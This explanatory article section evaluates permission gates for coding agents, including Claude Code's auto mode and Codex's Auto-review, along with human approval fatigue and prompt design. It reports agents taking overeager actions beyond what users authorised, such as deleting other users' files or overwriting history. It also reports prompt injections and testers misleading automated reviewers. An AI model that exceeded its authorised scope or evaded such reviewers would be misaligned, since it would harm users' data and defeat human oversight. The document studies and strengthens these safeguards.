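The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The result supports the claim that this version missed a substantial minority of overeager actions, but it can't give a precise rate. It also can't show that auto mode had improved by August, when it missed 11%, because that figure lies inside the same interval and the commands were different.

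The sample also excludes any overeager action that everyone overlooked, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. No separate group of people reviewed the same 52 actions, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

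#### When nobody has stated the limit

Auto mode did much worse on requests that leave the permitted targets unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on 128 such requests and found that 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions went through. Part of the reason was that auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, and those made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. These requests were ambiguous on purpose, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

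In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues found a likely cause. They ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team. The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and 132 of those broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

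Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again:

| Reviewer in | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

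Both kinds of error fell, which couldn't have happened just by making the reviewer stricter or more lenient. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. The scope sentence also changed the agents' own behaviour. In 384 new runs with it, no agent proposed a forbidden action.

Stating the rule didn't guarantee that the reviewer would apply it. In one set of decisions, Codex's reviewer rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. The reviewers were also inconsistent, so a tester has to run each case several times. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the same 24 forbidden actions in one round, 10 in another and 16 in a third.

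### Codex's Auto-review

Since April 2026, a Codex feature called Auto-review has let a separate reviewing agent answer Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the approver changes but the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

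1. 9,280 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review.
2. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7.
3. After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. Across OpenAI's internal use, sessions stopped to wait for a person roughly 200 times less often.

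Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer's judgement on four sets of cases:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as irreversible operations or weakened security | Denied 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | Denied 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of whole runs | Denied at least one action in 96.1% |

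The injection rate drops to 90.2% when the set also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The first row treats the staff's approvals as correct, but if the staff sometimes clicked without reading, some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials. No people reviewed the synthetic cases, so the results can't show whether Auto-review does better than a person.

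Auto-review also doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was evaluating its own product. It says its testers managed to mislead the reviewer and that users shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

In July, Anthropic commissioned a test of both products from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the reviewer appears to have stopped about two-thirds of them. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop, and the result is little evidence of how well it judges calls. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

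### Who should decide

#### The case for a person

A person may know things that nobody has written down. The real user would often know the rules missing from Yang and colleagues' requests, such as whose files an agent may delete. Priya may remember that the dishwasher hasn't come back yet. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

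But such knowledge only helps if the person reads the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions run without prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people who keep approving may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals isn't evidence that they trust the agent.

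#### The case for an automated reviewer

A model reviews the two-hundredth request as carefully as the first, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. For many users, the realistic alternative is no review, so a reviewer they leave on can prevent more harm than a stricter one they disable. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), this happened most often with full access on and both the sandbox and Auto-review off.

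Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant clicking but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. If ten sessions each contain one dangerous command and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. A system can still include a reviewer, but its sandbox and permissions have to limit the damage when the reviewer is wrong.

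#### The case for fewer, better-chosen prompts

If attention runs out, a system can spend it on the calls that matter. Let e be the share of dangerous calls that the system passes to a person, and b the share of those that the person blocks. The share of all dangerous calls that the person stops is then:

e × b

By Anthropic's figures, a tired tester stops 5% of the dangerous calls they review and a fresh one stops 17%. If the system asks about every call (e = 1), the tester tires and stops 5% of all dangerous calls. If it passes on only half of the dangerous calls but asks rarely enough to keep the tester fresh, the tester stops 0.5 × 17%, or 8.5%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument with a model of a tiring reviewer, in which the guard that asks more often has the worse outcome. Progent is similarly selective and needed approval for only about 6% of its policy updates.

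The same arithmetic shows the weakness of merely asking less. If fresh testers block only 17%, then 17% is the most that this method can achieve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no benefit from fewer prompts in a study of 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for:

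| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules the person had set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model forwarded all seven unrequested actions, so the second group had the chance to block every one. The third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted, which shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. The study doesn't refute the argument about fatigue, because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody.

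The prompt's content seems to matter more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show just the raw command on one line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of prompt in a study of 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

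| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

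Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information, but they took longer and wrongly refused slightly more requests. The benefit of the last step, from a log to a stated consequence, is uncertain because the adjusted difference could plausibly be zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers alert. People may read even a good prompt carelessly when unsafe requests are rare.

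Automated reviewers also benefit from seeing what a command does. `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project and could delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, first run each command in a disposable copy and give the reviewer a report of what changed. They tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, each paired with a safe task that used the same command. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks with auto mode's own review and in 6.9% with their method, and wrongful blocks on the safe tasks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Both reviewers used an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the performance of Anthropic's classifier. The method also works only if the software can undo the trial run, so it can't be used for actions such as sending an email or paying a refund.

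### Measuring the shop's own approver

The shop can combine these approaches. Its gate and refund service should reject any request that breaks a fixed rule before Priya sees it, so she can concentrate on those that need judgement. Her approval page should show the relevant facts together, such as "Refund £500 on a dishwasher. The warehouse has no record of its return."

To find out whether the approver notices bad requests, the shop can occasionally add a request for a disposable order to her queue, with payment disabled. Some of these requests should be wrong in a way she can see on the page, and each wrong request needs a nearly identical legitimate one. The wrong requests should be about as rare as they are in real work, because she would read more carefully than usual if half her queue were bad.
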